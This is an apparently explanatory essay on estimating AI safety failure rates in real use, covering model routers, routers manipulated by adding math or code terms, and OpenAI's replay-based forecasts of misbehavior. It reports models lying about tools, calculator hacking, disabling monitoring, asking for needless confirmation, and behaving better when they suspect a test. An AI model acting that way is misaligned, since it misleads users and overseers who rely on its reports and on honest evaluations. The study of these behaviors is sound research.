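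METR measured how long people's work took, not how the models behaved, so its figures can't be used to correct a safety test. But an experiment on model behavior could fail in the same way. If a company assigned models at random but let customers keep their most important requests out of the experiment, the experiment would miss the requests on which a failure could do the most harm. Jin and Syrgkanis's theorem would then not apply, because it requires the contexts to match the target population.

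The alternatives METR is considering have selection problems of their own. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks, but more developers might refuse to join. Giving everyone fixed tasks would remove the evidence about the work they would have chosen. Surveys avoid random assignment but rely on people's impressions. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about earlier gaps between how much people thought AI had helped and how much it had.

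### Participants in human uplift studies

METR's experiments are examples of human uplift studies, which measure how much access to AI changes what people can do. Governments and AI companies also use such studies to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies. The studies the experts discussed had a median of 110 participants, and most recruited whoever was available through partner organizations, social media or direct approaches.

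Researchers often can't recruit the people they most want to know about. Studies of misuse can't recruit a representative group of terrorists, so they rely on students or professionals, whose motives differ from an attacker's. One expert studying legal work used law students because practicing lawyers' time was too expensive, and random assignment doesn't make law students resemble practicing lawyers.

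Results also depend on participants' skill with AI. An expert from an AI company expected complete novices to gain little from a model because they wouldn't know how to use it, although the same people might succeed after six months of practice. A study of novices could therefore underestimate what a determined person could eventually do with the model. Researchers can measure participants' skill before assigning them to groups, train them, or report results separately by skill level. They can also reweight the results to account for dropouts, but this helps only to the extent that they have recorded why those people differ.

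One expert recommended using gradual product releases. If a company gives a new model to some regions first because it lacks the computing capacity to serve everyone, researchers can compare the two groups without recruiting volunteers. Paskov and colleagues also mention releases staggered by type of user, but these need more care because if paying customers get the model first, the comparison again mixes the model's effect with differences between paying and non-paying users.

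## Systems that route requests between models

When software called a router picks the model that answers a request, the product's failure rate depends on the router as well as the models. The company running the router can log each choice and the information used to make it, whereas it can only guess why users choose a model themselves. But the company can also change the router at any time, which may change the failure rate even if every model stays the same.

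### How ChatGPT has routed requests

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needed tools, and any explicit request such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals from real use: when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. Once a user reached a usage limit, a "mini" version of each model took over. The same question could therefore go to any of four models, depending partly on how much the person had used ChatGPT.

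Because of this training, users' preferences could affect even requests where nobody had chosen a model. If impatient people often switched away from the reasoning model on tax questions, for instance, the router might learn to send that model fewer of them, including those from people who would have waited.

OpenAI added routing for safety in September 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that when a conversation touched on sensitive and emotional topics, the system might switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics (quoted in Willison, 2025). The router made this choice separately for each message, and the switch was temporary. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on October 3 made GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, as good as the reasoning model at responding to people in acute distress, so the router began sending those conversations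 to Instant.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that in December OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions from people on the free and Go plans to a reasoning model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* puts the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions. Their default became GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series. Instant therefore probably received a harder mix of questions than it would have with the router, and could have failed more often in use for that reason alone.

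Customers could also change the routing. In June 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* explained how to turn off automatic switching between Instant and Thinking, the reasoning model. On the Enterprise plan, administrators could send the router's reasoning requests to a smaller model, Thinking mini. Employees of two companies could therefore ask ChatGPT the same question and get answers from different models.

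With GPT-6, individual subscribers mostly set the level of thinking themselves, but some routing remains. The late November 2026 version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* states that ChatGPT may switch to another model after a user reaches a limit on thinking. On the $200 Pro plan, users who exhaust their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance move to GPT-5.6 at medium thinking. On the Business plan, ChatGPT can add reasoning automatically while Instant is selected, though OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* explains how users can adjust this. In October, OpenAI stated that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety". The November version of the page lacks that sentence. The switching may have ended, or OpenAI may only have shortened the page.

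### The failure rate of a routed system

Let *s* be the share of requests that a model receives and *f* its failure rate on those requests. With models numbered 1, 2 and so on, the system's failure rate is

*s*₁*f*₁ + *s*₂*f*₂ + …

The same formula applies when users choose the model. It requires each model's failure rate on the requests that model receives, but a forced test usually gives that model's average failure rate over all the requests in the test.

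Suppose a model fails when it claims to have checked a source but hasn't. Model B solves hard problems better than model A but makes more of these false claims. The router considers only difficulty, so it sends B the hardest 20% of requests.

| | Hardest 20% | Other 80% | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Model B | 10% | 5% | 6% |
| Routed system | 10% (from B) | 0.5% (from A) | 2.4% |

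The system's rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.5%, or 2.4%. This differs from both models' averages (2% and 6%) and from the traffic-weighted mean of those averages, which is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6%, or 2.8%.

List's covariance formula accounts for the difference. With *P* now marking the requests that the router sends to a model, and *b* still the model's failure rate on each request, adding up the formula over the models gives

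system's rate = averages weighted by traffic + sum of Cov(*P*, *b*) over the models

The covariance is −1.2 percentage points for A, because the router sends it the requests it handles well, and +0.8 points for B, which gets the requests it handles badly. Together they lower the estimate from 2.8% to 2.4%. The two errors partly cancel here, but another router could produce errors in the same direction.

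The routed system also makes more false claims than A would alone (2.4% compared with 2%). *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) shows that the difference in failure rate between a router and a single fixed model is exactly the share of requests the router sends to other models, times the difference in failure rates on those requests. Here that is 0.2 × (10% − 8%), or 0.4 points.

Sending easy requests to the worse model isn't always the safer choice. By the same formula, if B got a quarter of the easy requests instead of all the hard ones, it would still handle 20% of traffic, but the system would fail 2.9% of the time, because B is only 2 points worse than A on hard requests and 4.5 points worse on easy ones. To reduce failures, a router has to predict the difference between the models' failure rates on a request, which may not depend on how difficult the request is.

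Usage limits add another model to the calculation. Suppose that after a user reaches the limit on B, hard requests go to a mini model that fails on 15% of them. That user faces a failure rate of 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 15%, or 3.4%, while a user under the limit still faces 2.4%. An average over all users would hide this difference, and so would a test run on a fresh account.

### Requests a safety router misses

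When a system routes sensitive messages to a safer model, the outcome depends on how well the router recognizes them. Suppose the default model responds badly to 5% of messages from people in distress and the safer model to 1%. If the router catches 90% of these messages, one might expect a failure rate of 1.4% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5%).

That calculation assumes that the missed messages are typical. The router is more likely to miss people who mention their distress only indirectly, and the default model may overlook the same hints. If it responds badly to 20% of the missed messages, the system's rate is 2.9%, about twice the estimate. The default model's average could still be 5% if it did better on the messages that the router caught. An evaluator would have to look for failures among the messages that the router didn't flag.

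An earlier study, *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025), found that some routers sent most harmful requests to the wrong model. Its DSC benchmark contains requests from several categories, many simple enough that a weak model would answer as well as a strong one. The study tested two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock and three open-source routers trained on about 80,000 human votes comparing two models' answers and 120,000 synthetic comparisons judged by GPT-4. The table shows how often each router chose the stronger of its two models.

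| Router | Simple code | Simple math | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| BERT classifier | 100% | 98% | 8% |
| Llama classifier | 92% | 100% | 48% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Llama models | 32% | 70% | 69% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude models | 30% | 64% | 10% |
| Random choice | 57% | 50% | 50% |

The open-source routers sent nearly all code and math requests to the stronger model, however easy they were. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the routers chose by category instead of difficulty. Adding mathematical or coding terms to requests from other categories, such as writing and role-play, changed the router's choice 98% of the time on average. Raising the router's cutoff from 0.6 to 0.8 reduced the share of math requests going to the stronger model from 100% to zero.

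The safety test used GPT-4o as the strong model and Mistral 7B as the weak one. GPT-4o complied with none of the plainly worded harmful requests, while Mistral complied with all of them. A system that sends 4% of such requests to GPT-4o and the rest to Mistral would comply with 96%, compared with 50% if it chose between the two models at random. GPT-4o's perfect score would be almost irrelevant to the system's safety.

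Kassem and colleagues suspect that the training data caused this, and found that 45 of the 48 harmful requests sent to the weak model closely resembled examples in that data. One possible reason is that people who vote on answers prefer models that comply over models that refuse. GPT-5's router also learned partly from users' preferences, but OpenAI trained it on correctness too and later added the routing for sensitive topics, so it may not have had the same weakness. The benchmark shows how a router can undo a model's safety training, but its figures are no guide to current products because it included only 50 harmful requests and all its models are now old.

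### Whether a router beats one good model

A company that could use a single model needs to know whether routing would do better. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) tested routing methods on ordinary performance, using 33 models and 21 datasets. Most methods did about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, failed to reliably beat a simple baseline. All fell far short of a perfect router that always picks the best model for each request.

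Bhatti and Vaddina object to how comparisons between a router and a single model choose the single model. One baseline in *LLMRouterBench* is the model with the highest average accuracy on the evaluation data. A company can't choose its model this way, because it has to choose before the requests arrive. The fair baseline is the model that did best on earlier data. The selection cost is how much worse that model does on the evaluation data than the one picked with hindsight.

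To measure this cost for safety, Bhatti and Vaddina used published results from 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories. When they split the requests randomly into training and test data, so that every category could appear in both, the selection cost was 0.3 to 3 percentage points of harmful responses, depending on how many models were available. When the test requests came from categories missing from the training data, the cost was 4.5 to 11.3 percentage points. The second test is arguably closer to what a safety router faces, since people keep finding new kinds of harmful request.

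The choice of rival reversed the result. The table shows the share of harmful responses in a second run with held-out categories.

| Models available | Best model, picked with hindsight | Best model on earlier data | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router did much worse than the model picked with hindsight, but slightly better on average than the model a company could really have picked. Almost all of this small gain came from settling on a better single model. In 82% to 91% of cases, the router sent every test request to the same model that had done best on earlier data, and the median gain was zero.

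Routing did much better on familiar categories. With random splits, the router beat even the model picked with hindsight by 1.5 to 3.6 points on average. Its value therefore depends on how closely future requests resemble its training data. A router for a shop's customer messages might keep its advantage for years, while one meant to catch new forms of misuse might lose it quickly.

The size of the loss from selection is less certain than its direction. With all 44 models and held-out categories, the loss was 11.3 points when a response counted as harmful if either of two AI judges marked it so, but 1.2 points when one of those judges was used alone. Leaving out copyright requests reduced the difference between held-out and random splits for two models from 4.1 points to 1.1. Bhatti and Vaddina chose seven safety datasets by fixed rules, and three showed a clear difference by the criterion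 they had set in advance. On *LLMRouterBench*'s own data, picking the best model from its full pool with hindsight caused no loss.

A model with a low rate of harmful responses may also refuse more harmless requests, which these comparisons leave out. Among the 44 models, the one with the lowest rate of harmful responses refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. A router trained only to avoid harm would tend to favor that model, and the product would look safer partly because it refused more requests.

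### Routing within an agent's task

An agent may call a model dozens of times to complete one request, and a router can choose a different model for each call. *TwinRouterBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for this kind of routing because existing ones tested routers only on single prompts. It measures whether routers cut cost without losing quality, but not how often a routed agent misbehaves. OpenAI's Dots, agents that keep working between conversations, will choose a model for each task and can use several for one job, according to *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* (Sood, 2026).

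The formula for routed systems still gives the failure rate for individual calls, but not for whole tasks. If each of 20 calls had an independent 2.4% chance of failure, 38% of tasks would contain at least one failure. In practice the calls aren't independent, because each affects what the next model receives. Suppose a cheap model handles the early steps and deletes the wrong file, and a stronger model then takes over and must decide whether to report it. If the stronger model hides the deletion, the failure will be logged as its own, although it would never have faced that decision if it had done the early steps itself.

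Bhatti and Vaddina estimate what routing could achieve if it chose one model for an agent's whole run. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents with tools can encounter malicious instructions. Even a perfect router would have reduced harm by only one or two percentage points, mainly because one model was already nearly perfect. The result therefore doesn't show how much routing would help among models with different weaknesses, or what switching models partway through a run would do. They cite evidence that estimates of such a switch's effect from recorded runs get the outcome wrong about as often as perfect routing would have prevented harm, which leaves little chance of detecting the benefit.

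### What a buyer can learn from each model's score

Developers often publish safety scores for each model even when a router chooses between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) says that the "Auto" setting would route each query to the more suitable model, but it scores Instant and Thinking separately. OpenAI built the main tests from difficult cases that its earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

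A model's score can even change in the opposite direction from its behavior in use. OpenAI's staged tests of emotional reliance look for responses that encourage an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on these tests, but it did better in early measurements of live use, with high statistical confidence. Both results may be correct, because the staged conversations were typically very long and began with bad responses from older models.

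The models' separate scores do limit the product's failure rate, which can't exceed the sum of their average failure rates however the router assigns requests. This holds if the test matches the buyer's requests and each request gets a single reply from one model. For A and B, the limit is 8%. The limit is useful when every model's rate is close to zero. If four models each help with one in 10,000 dangerous requests, the product helps with at most four in 10,000.

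When the averages are larger, the ceiling is not very informative. Suppose one model fails on 10% of medical questions and never on legal ones, another does the reverse, and a buyer asks equal numbers of medical and legal questions. Each model would fail on 5% of the buyer's questions. A router that sends each question to the model that never fails on that subject would bring the product's failure rate down to zero, while one that always picks the other model would raise it to 10%.

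The ceiling also requires a score for every model that might answer, including the smaller ones that take over at usage limits. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card concentrates on the two main models and covers the others in an appendix. A buyer may even struggle to find out which models might answer. In October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* stated that free users would get GPT-6 Luna, but in late November its page on ChatGPT's models still listed GPT-5.6 Luna for them.

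To estimate the product's failure rate, a buyer would need to know how much of each kind of request goes to each model and how often that model fails on it. Even with each model's failure rate in real conversations, such as the rates OpenAI forecasts before release, the buyer would still have to weight those rates by the router's traffic. It is simpler to test the whole product with the buyer's own requests, account settings and usage limits. If the true failure rate were 2.4%, a random sample of 1,000 requests would usually give an estimate within one percentage point of it. That is accurate enough for common errors but not for rare disasters. The estimate would also hold only until the vendor next changed the router, as OpenAI did for at least some ChatGPT users in September, October and December of 2025.

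## Replaying real conversations before release

A developer about to replace one model with another already has a large record of what people ask. OpenAI uses this record in a method it calls deployment simulation, in which the new model gets real conversations from the old model's users and writes the next reply. The test situations therefore come from users' and routers' choices rather than an evaluator's idea of what might go wrong. Williams and colleagues checked how well the method forecasts misbehavior in ChatGPT by comparing its forecasts with what happened after release.

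### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 to compare two mortgages and then asked for the total interest on each. Evaluators first pick a user message at random from recent conversations, here the question about interest, and keep the conversation up to and including that message, which is called the prefix. They then discard GPT-5.2's next reply and have the new model write one instead.

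Third, an automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior not yet listed. Fourth, the developer adds any new kinds to the list, settles on a grading instruction for each kind, and measures how often each occurs, which gives the forecast. Fifth, if the developer releases the model, it runs the same graders on the model's real conversations to see how far off the forecast was.

Williams and colleagues write *r*(X → Y) for the rate of a behavior when model X answers prefixes from model Y's users, and *r*(X) for the rate in X's own deployment. For GPT-5.4, they used *r*(5.4 → 5.2) to predict *r*(5.4). In List's terms, the test copies the entry process of the target setting only roughly, because GPT-5.4's users may ask for different things than GPT-5.2's did.

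The simulation covers only one reply. Simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments. But in a long conversation, all the earlier replies in a replay come from the old model, so the replay doesn't test how the new model would behave after its own earlier replies.

### The forecasts and their rivals

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and about 200,000 each were with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

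Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of behavior for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. GPT-5 Thinking graded the final reply in each conversation.

The team publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore blind to the outcomes, but not made entirely in advance. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

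The simulation was compared with two baselines. The first was OpenAI's existing test of "challenging prompts", which are real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The second was the assumption that every rate would be the same as the previous model's.

### Right about direction, less so about rates

The simulation was better than the hard prompts at predicting whether a behavior would become more or less common. Among the nine kinds of disallowed content that both methods covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts for 7 (54%). The results are closer when smaller changes are included, with the simulation right for 20 of 27 and the hard prompts for 16.

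Three of the hard prompts' six misses on large changes were ties. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test could not register a change, while the rate in use rose, fell by more than half and then rose almost sixfold. (The first two of these changes rest on a handful of cases.)

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecast and realized rates correlated at 0.91 across the three releases on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same at any level. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as 15 or 6.7.

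The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviors are always far more common than others. Across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that nothing would change. The table shows some of those rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
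| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, which no one could have learned from the old rates. It missed the rise in emotional reliance, and its forecasts were below the actual rate in 8 of 11 categories of disallowed content.

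Williams and colleagues had registered a statistical test of whether the simulation would beat the no-change assumption. If a behavior appears in *K* of *N* replies and the forecast was *p*, the penalty is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

which is larger the less probable the forecast made the observed count. The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. Chance alone would produce a result at least as favorable about two times in three (*p* = 0.66), so the test gave no support to the claim that the simulation was better.

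Common behaviors dominate this average. The simulation would have come out ahead if made-up facts were excluded, and much further behind if lies about tools were. The result is also fragile. A clerical error put the registered rate of made-up facts for GPT-5.2 at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. Correcting that figure moved *p* from 0.20 to 0.66.

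The simulation was closer than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where they changed less. This is partly because assuming no change is naturally more accurate when little changes. The result for large changes is encouraging, since those matter most to a decision about release. But nobody knows beforehand which rates will change a lot, so a developer can't use the simulation for those and last year's rates for the rest.

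For 6 of 9 kinds of disallowed content, the simulation's estimates were also closer to the actual rates than the hard-prompt estimates were (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. They also converted hard-prompt scores into rates by fitting a line for each category to data from only three earlier models, so the hard-prompt estimates were not a strong baseline.

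The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. This behavior was 21 times more common than forecast, whereas using the old rate as the forecast would have been off by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

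### Two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the new model's users bring different conversations, or because the simulation differs from the real product in some other way. After release, the developer can separate the two by replaying the new model's own conversations:

*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)]

The first bracket compares the same model's responses to two sets of prefixes in the same simulation, so any difference comes from the prefixes. The second keeps the model and prefixes the same, so any difference comes from the simulated environment. If a behavior occurs 20 times per 100,000 in use, 10 times in a replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations and 8 times in a replay of GPT-5.2's, the environment accounts for a factor of 2 and the prefixes for a factor of 1.25. The two effects can also go in opposite directions and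 partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was generating the replies with different software than the real product uses. They have since fixed this.

The first bracket directly measures a narrow kind of selection, the difference between users of one version of ChatGPT and users of the next, a few months later. People had little reason to start asking for very different things in that time, and Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same stability after a jump in what models can do. The prefixes also contain the old model's replies, so the factor of 2.5 includes the effect of those replies as well as the effect of the users' requests. Ensign and colleagues' results suggest that the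 effect of the replies could be larger for some behaviors.

The mix of conversations also changes while a single model is in service. In many categories, the rate varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also updating the models' instructions during those weeks. The forecasts drew on prefixes from a long period of past use, and Williams and colleagues now think the most recent conversations might have been better.

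### Looking for misbehavior nobody has listed

Replaying ordinary conversations may reveal new behaviors, while a forced test can find only what its author thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their auditor on a simulated release of that model. It found the behavior even though the old conversations contained no examples of it, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release.

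This is only one success, and the auditor found a fairly common behavior in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, the auditor found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind of misaligned behavior occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. A behavior at that rate should appear about 20 times in the sample, with less than a 1% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. But the conclusion assumes that the auditor never misses a behavior that appears at least 10 times, and one discovery is weak evidence for that assumption.

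### Does the model take a replay for a test?

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed a separate copy of the model a finished conversation and asked whether it came from real use or a test. They also used two monitors to search the model's written reasoning. One looked for statements that the model was undergoing an alignment evaluation, and the other looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model.

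| Conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

The 5.4% are mistakes, many of them made on conversations in which people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The model made about as many mistakes on the replays, so it had no sign that they weren't real.

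The near-100% figures need more careful interpretation because the model often relied on obvious format cues, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its reasoning on the capability tests never mentioned an alignment test. The 26.8% for scheming tests comes mostly from one large set about sabotaging safety research, where the figure was 43.7%. The figure was below 1% in ten of the other 14 sets and at most about 14% in the other four.

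Replays largely removed the signs of evaluation awareness in chat, but they don't guarantee good measurement. GPT-5.2 could not tell the simulation from real use, yet the simulation still forecast some behaviors poorly.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

An agent's next step may depend on hundreds of calls to tools that read files, run programs or contact a server. By the time of a replay, the files and servers have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast.

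Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, with GPT-5.5 taking over from GPT-5.4. The simulator had access to the record of the original task and read-only access to some network services. It could also run commands in a copy of the code from that time and look up responses from other tasks.

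To check the realism, the researchers showed another model the real and simulated endings of a task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time, about chance, when it had all four. Replays of GPT-5.4's own tasks also produced rates of misbehavior similar to the real ones.

The record of the original task helps least when the new model acts differently from the old one. That is a drawback for safety testing, because a new kind of misbehavior is likely to involve something the old model didn't do. The aggregate score could look good even if the simulation is poor in those cases.

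Realism has been harder to maintain with newer models. The simulated endings fooled the judge 42% of the time in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and 42.6% of the time in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). (A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model.) The judge for both was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than the judge in the original study, so part of the decline may come from a better judge.

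The GPT-6 replay covered 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, such as disabling a monitoring system, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 on the same tasks. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replays and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. Astra may therefore have behaved better partly because it suspected a test. OpenAI removed every task on which either model's reasoning showed this suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Suspicion is therefore a less likely explanation for the difference, but it could still have affected behavior without appearing in either model's reasoning.

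Even so, replays aroused much less suspicion than staged tests. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran Astra through six scenarios designed to elicit deception and sabotage, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% or 50.6% of runs, depending on how long it was allowed to reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra either way.

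### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators can't see ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether they could use WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, which Ensign and colleagues had used to estimate how often models leave conversations. For each of three newer models, Williams and colleagues replaced the final reply in 100,000 conversations with one from that model, then compared the rates of misbehavior with those in ChatGPT.

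With WildChat conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would do better on a given behavior 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years out of date, but a weak basis for choosing between two similar models.

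Graders used the model's full reasoning to judge whether it was being deceptive, but outsiders usually can't read that reasoning. Without it, the average error for misaligned behavior rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that chance could explain.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For six behaviors related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. The cause is probably the mix of conversations. About two thirds of those in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

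A public collection also allows comparisons between companies, which can't share their logs. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating high-stakes scenarios, the WildChat and Petri rankings were nearly identical (rank correlation 0.97).

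This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal how a model would act when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a more mundane explanation, that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults such as making things up or complying too readily. They don't know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. Switching to a different OpenAI judge hardly changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out such a bias.

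### The selection that remains

OpenAI's replays leave out much of ChatGPT's use and all use of the models outside ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations from employees, Enterprise accounts, and users who don't allow OpenAI to train on their data. They also excluded temporary chats, API traffic, Codex, and, for technical reasons, conversations with file attachments. They describe their rates as most representative of the remaining traffic.

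The check after release excludes the same conversations as the forecast, so it can't reveal an error caused by excluding them. Suppose the excluded conversations make up 40% of all use, and a behavior occurs 30 times per 100,000 replies in them but 10 times in the rest. A forecast of 10 would match the rate measured after release, even though the rate across all use would be 18. The forecast could also be too high if the behavior is rarer in the excluded conversations. Someone who turns on a temporary chat may have something sensitive to discuss, but a company that uses the API to sort invoices gives a model few chances to encourage emotional reliance.

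The old log also lacks messages that a better model might have received. If GPT-5.2's first answer was so poor that the user gave up, there is no second message to replay. People may also bring a stronger model tasks that they never tried with the weaker one. And if the new model has a new tool, such as one for sending email, the old conversations don't show how people will use it.

Routing also affects which conversations are in the log. Williams and colleagues studied only Thinking models, so OpenAI's December 2025 change to routing for free users may have altered the mix of prefixes even if what people wanted stayed the same.

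OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Sampling more heavily from the conversations most likely to go wrong, and then correcting for the oversampling, could lower that limit, but only for failures that a prefix from a past conversation can trigger.

### Hard prompts and ordinary ones in system cards

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card of August 2025 introduced a harder safety test and described its conversations as "representative of production data". Later cards call them representative of challenging examples, which is a very different claim. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) also reports results from ordinary prompts, so readers can compare the two.

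On the hard prompts, GPT-5.4 gave a disallowed reply in 21% of the harassment cases. For ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with the harassment policy, leaving about 47 violations per 100,000. That estimate was closer to the realized rate of 63.4 per 100,000 than the study's later forecast of 36.5. The table compares the hard-prompt results with the rates Williams and colleagues measured in actual use.

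| Disallowed content | Failures on hard prompts | Failures in use, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

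The hard-prompt rate is about 60 times the rate in use for sexual content and more than 1,200 times for graphic violence, so no single factor converts one column to the other. Sexual content was eight times as common in use as graphic violence, but the hard-prompt scores would have made graphic violence look like the bigger problem.

A model can fail more often in use than on the hard prompts. GPT-5.4 passed every test of nonviolent wrongdoing but failed 11 times per 100,000 replies in use. A new model may have learned to handle the cases its predecessors got wrong while failing on others.

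OpenAI continued the practice in the next two cards. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a harassment failure rate of 17.8% on hard prompts and about 0.056% on ordinary ones, with a warning that the second kind of estimate is sometimes significantly biased. The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000, about a sixth of GPT-5.5's 56. Most of this drop probably comes from changes in how OpenAI ran the simulation and graded the replies, because its own comparison of the two models found no significant change in harassment.

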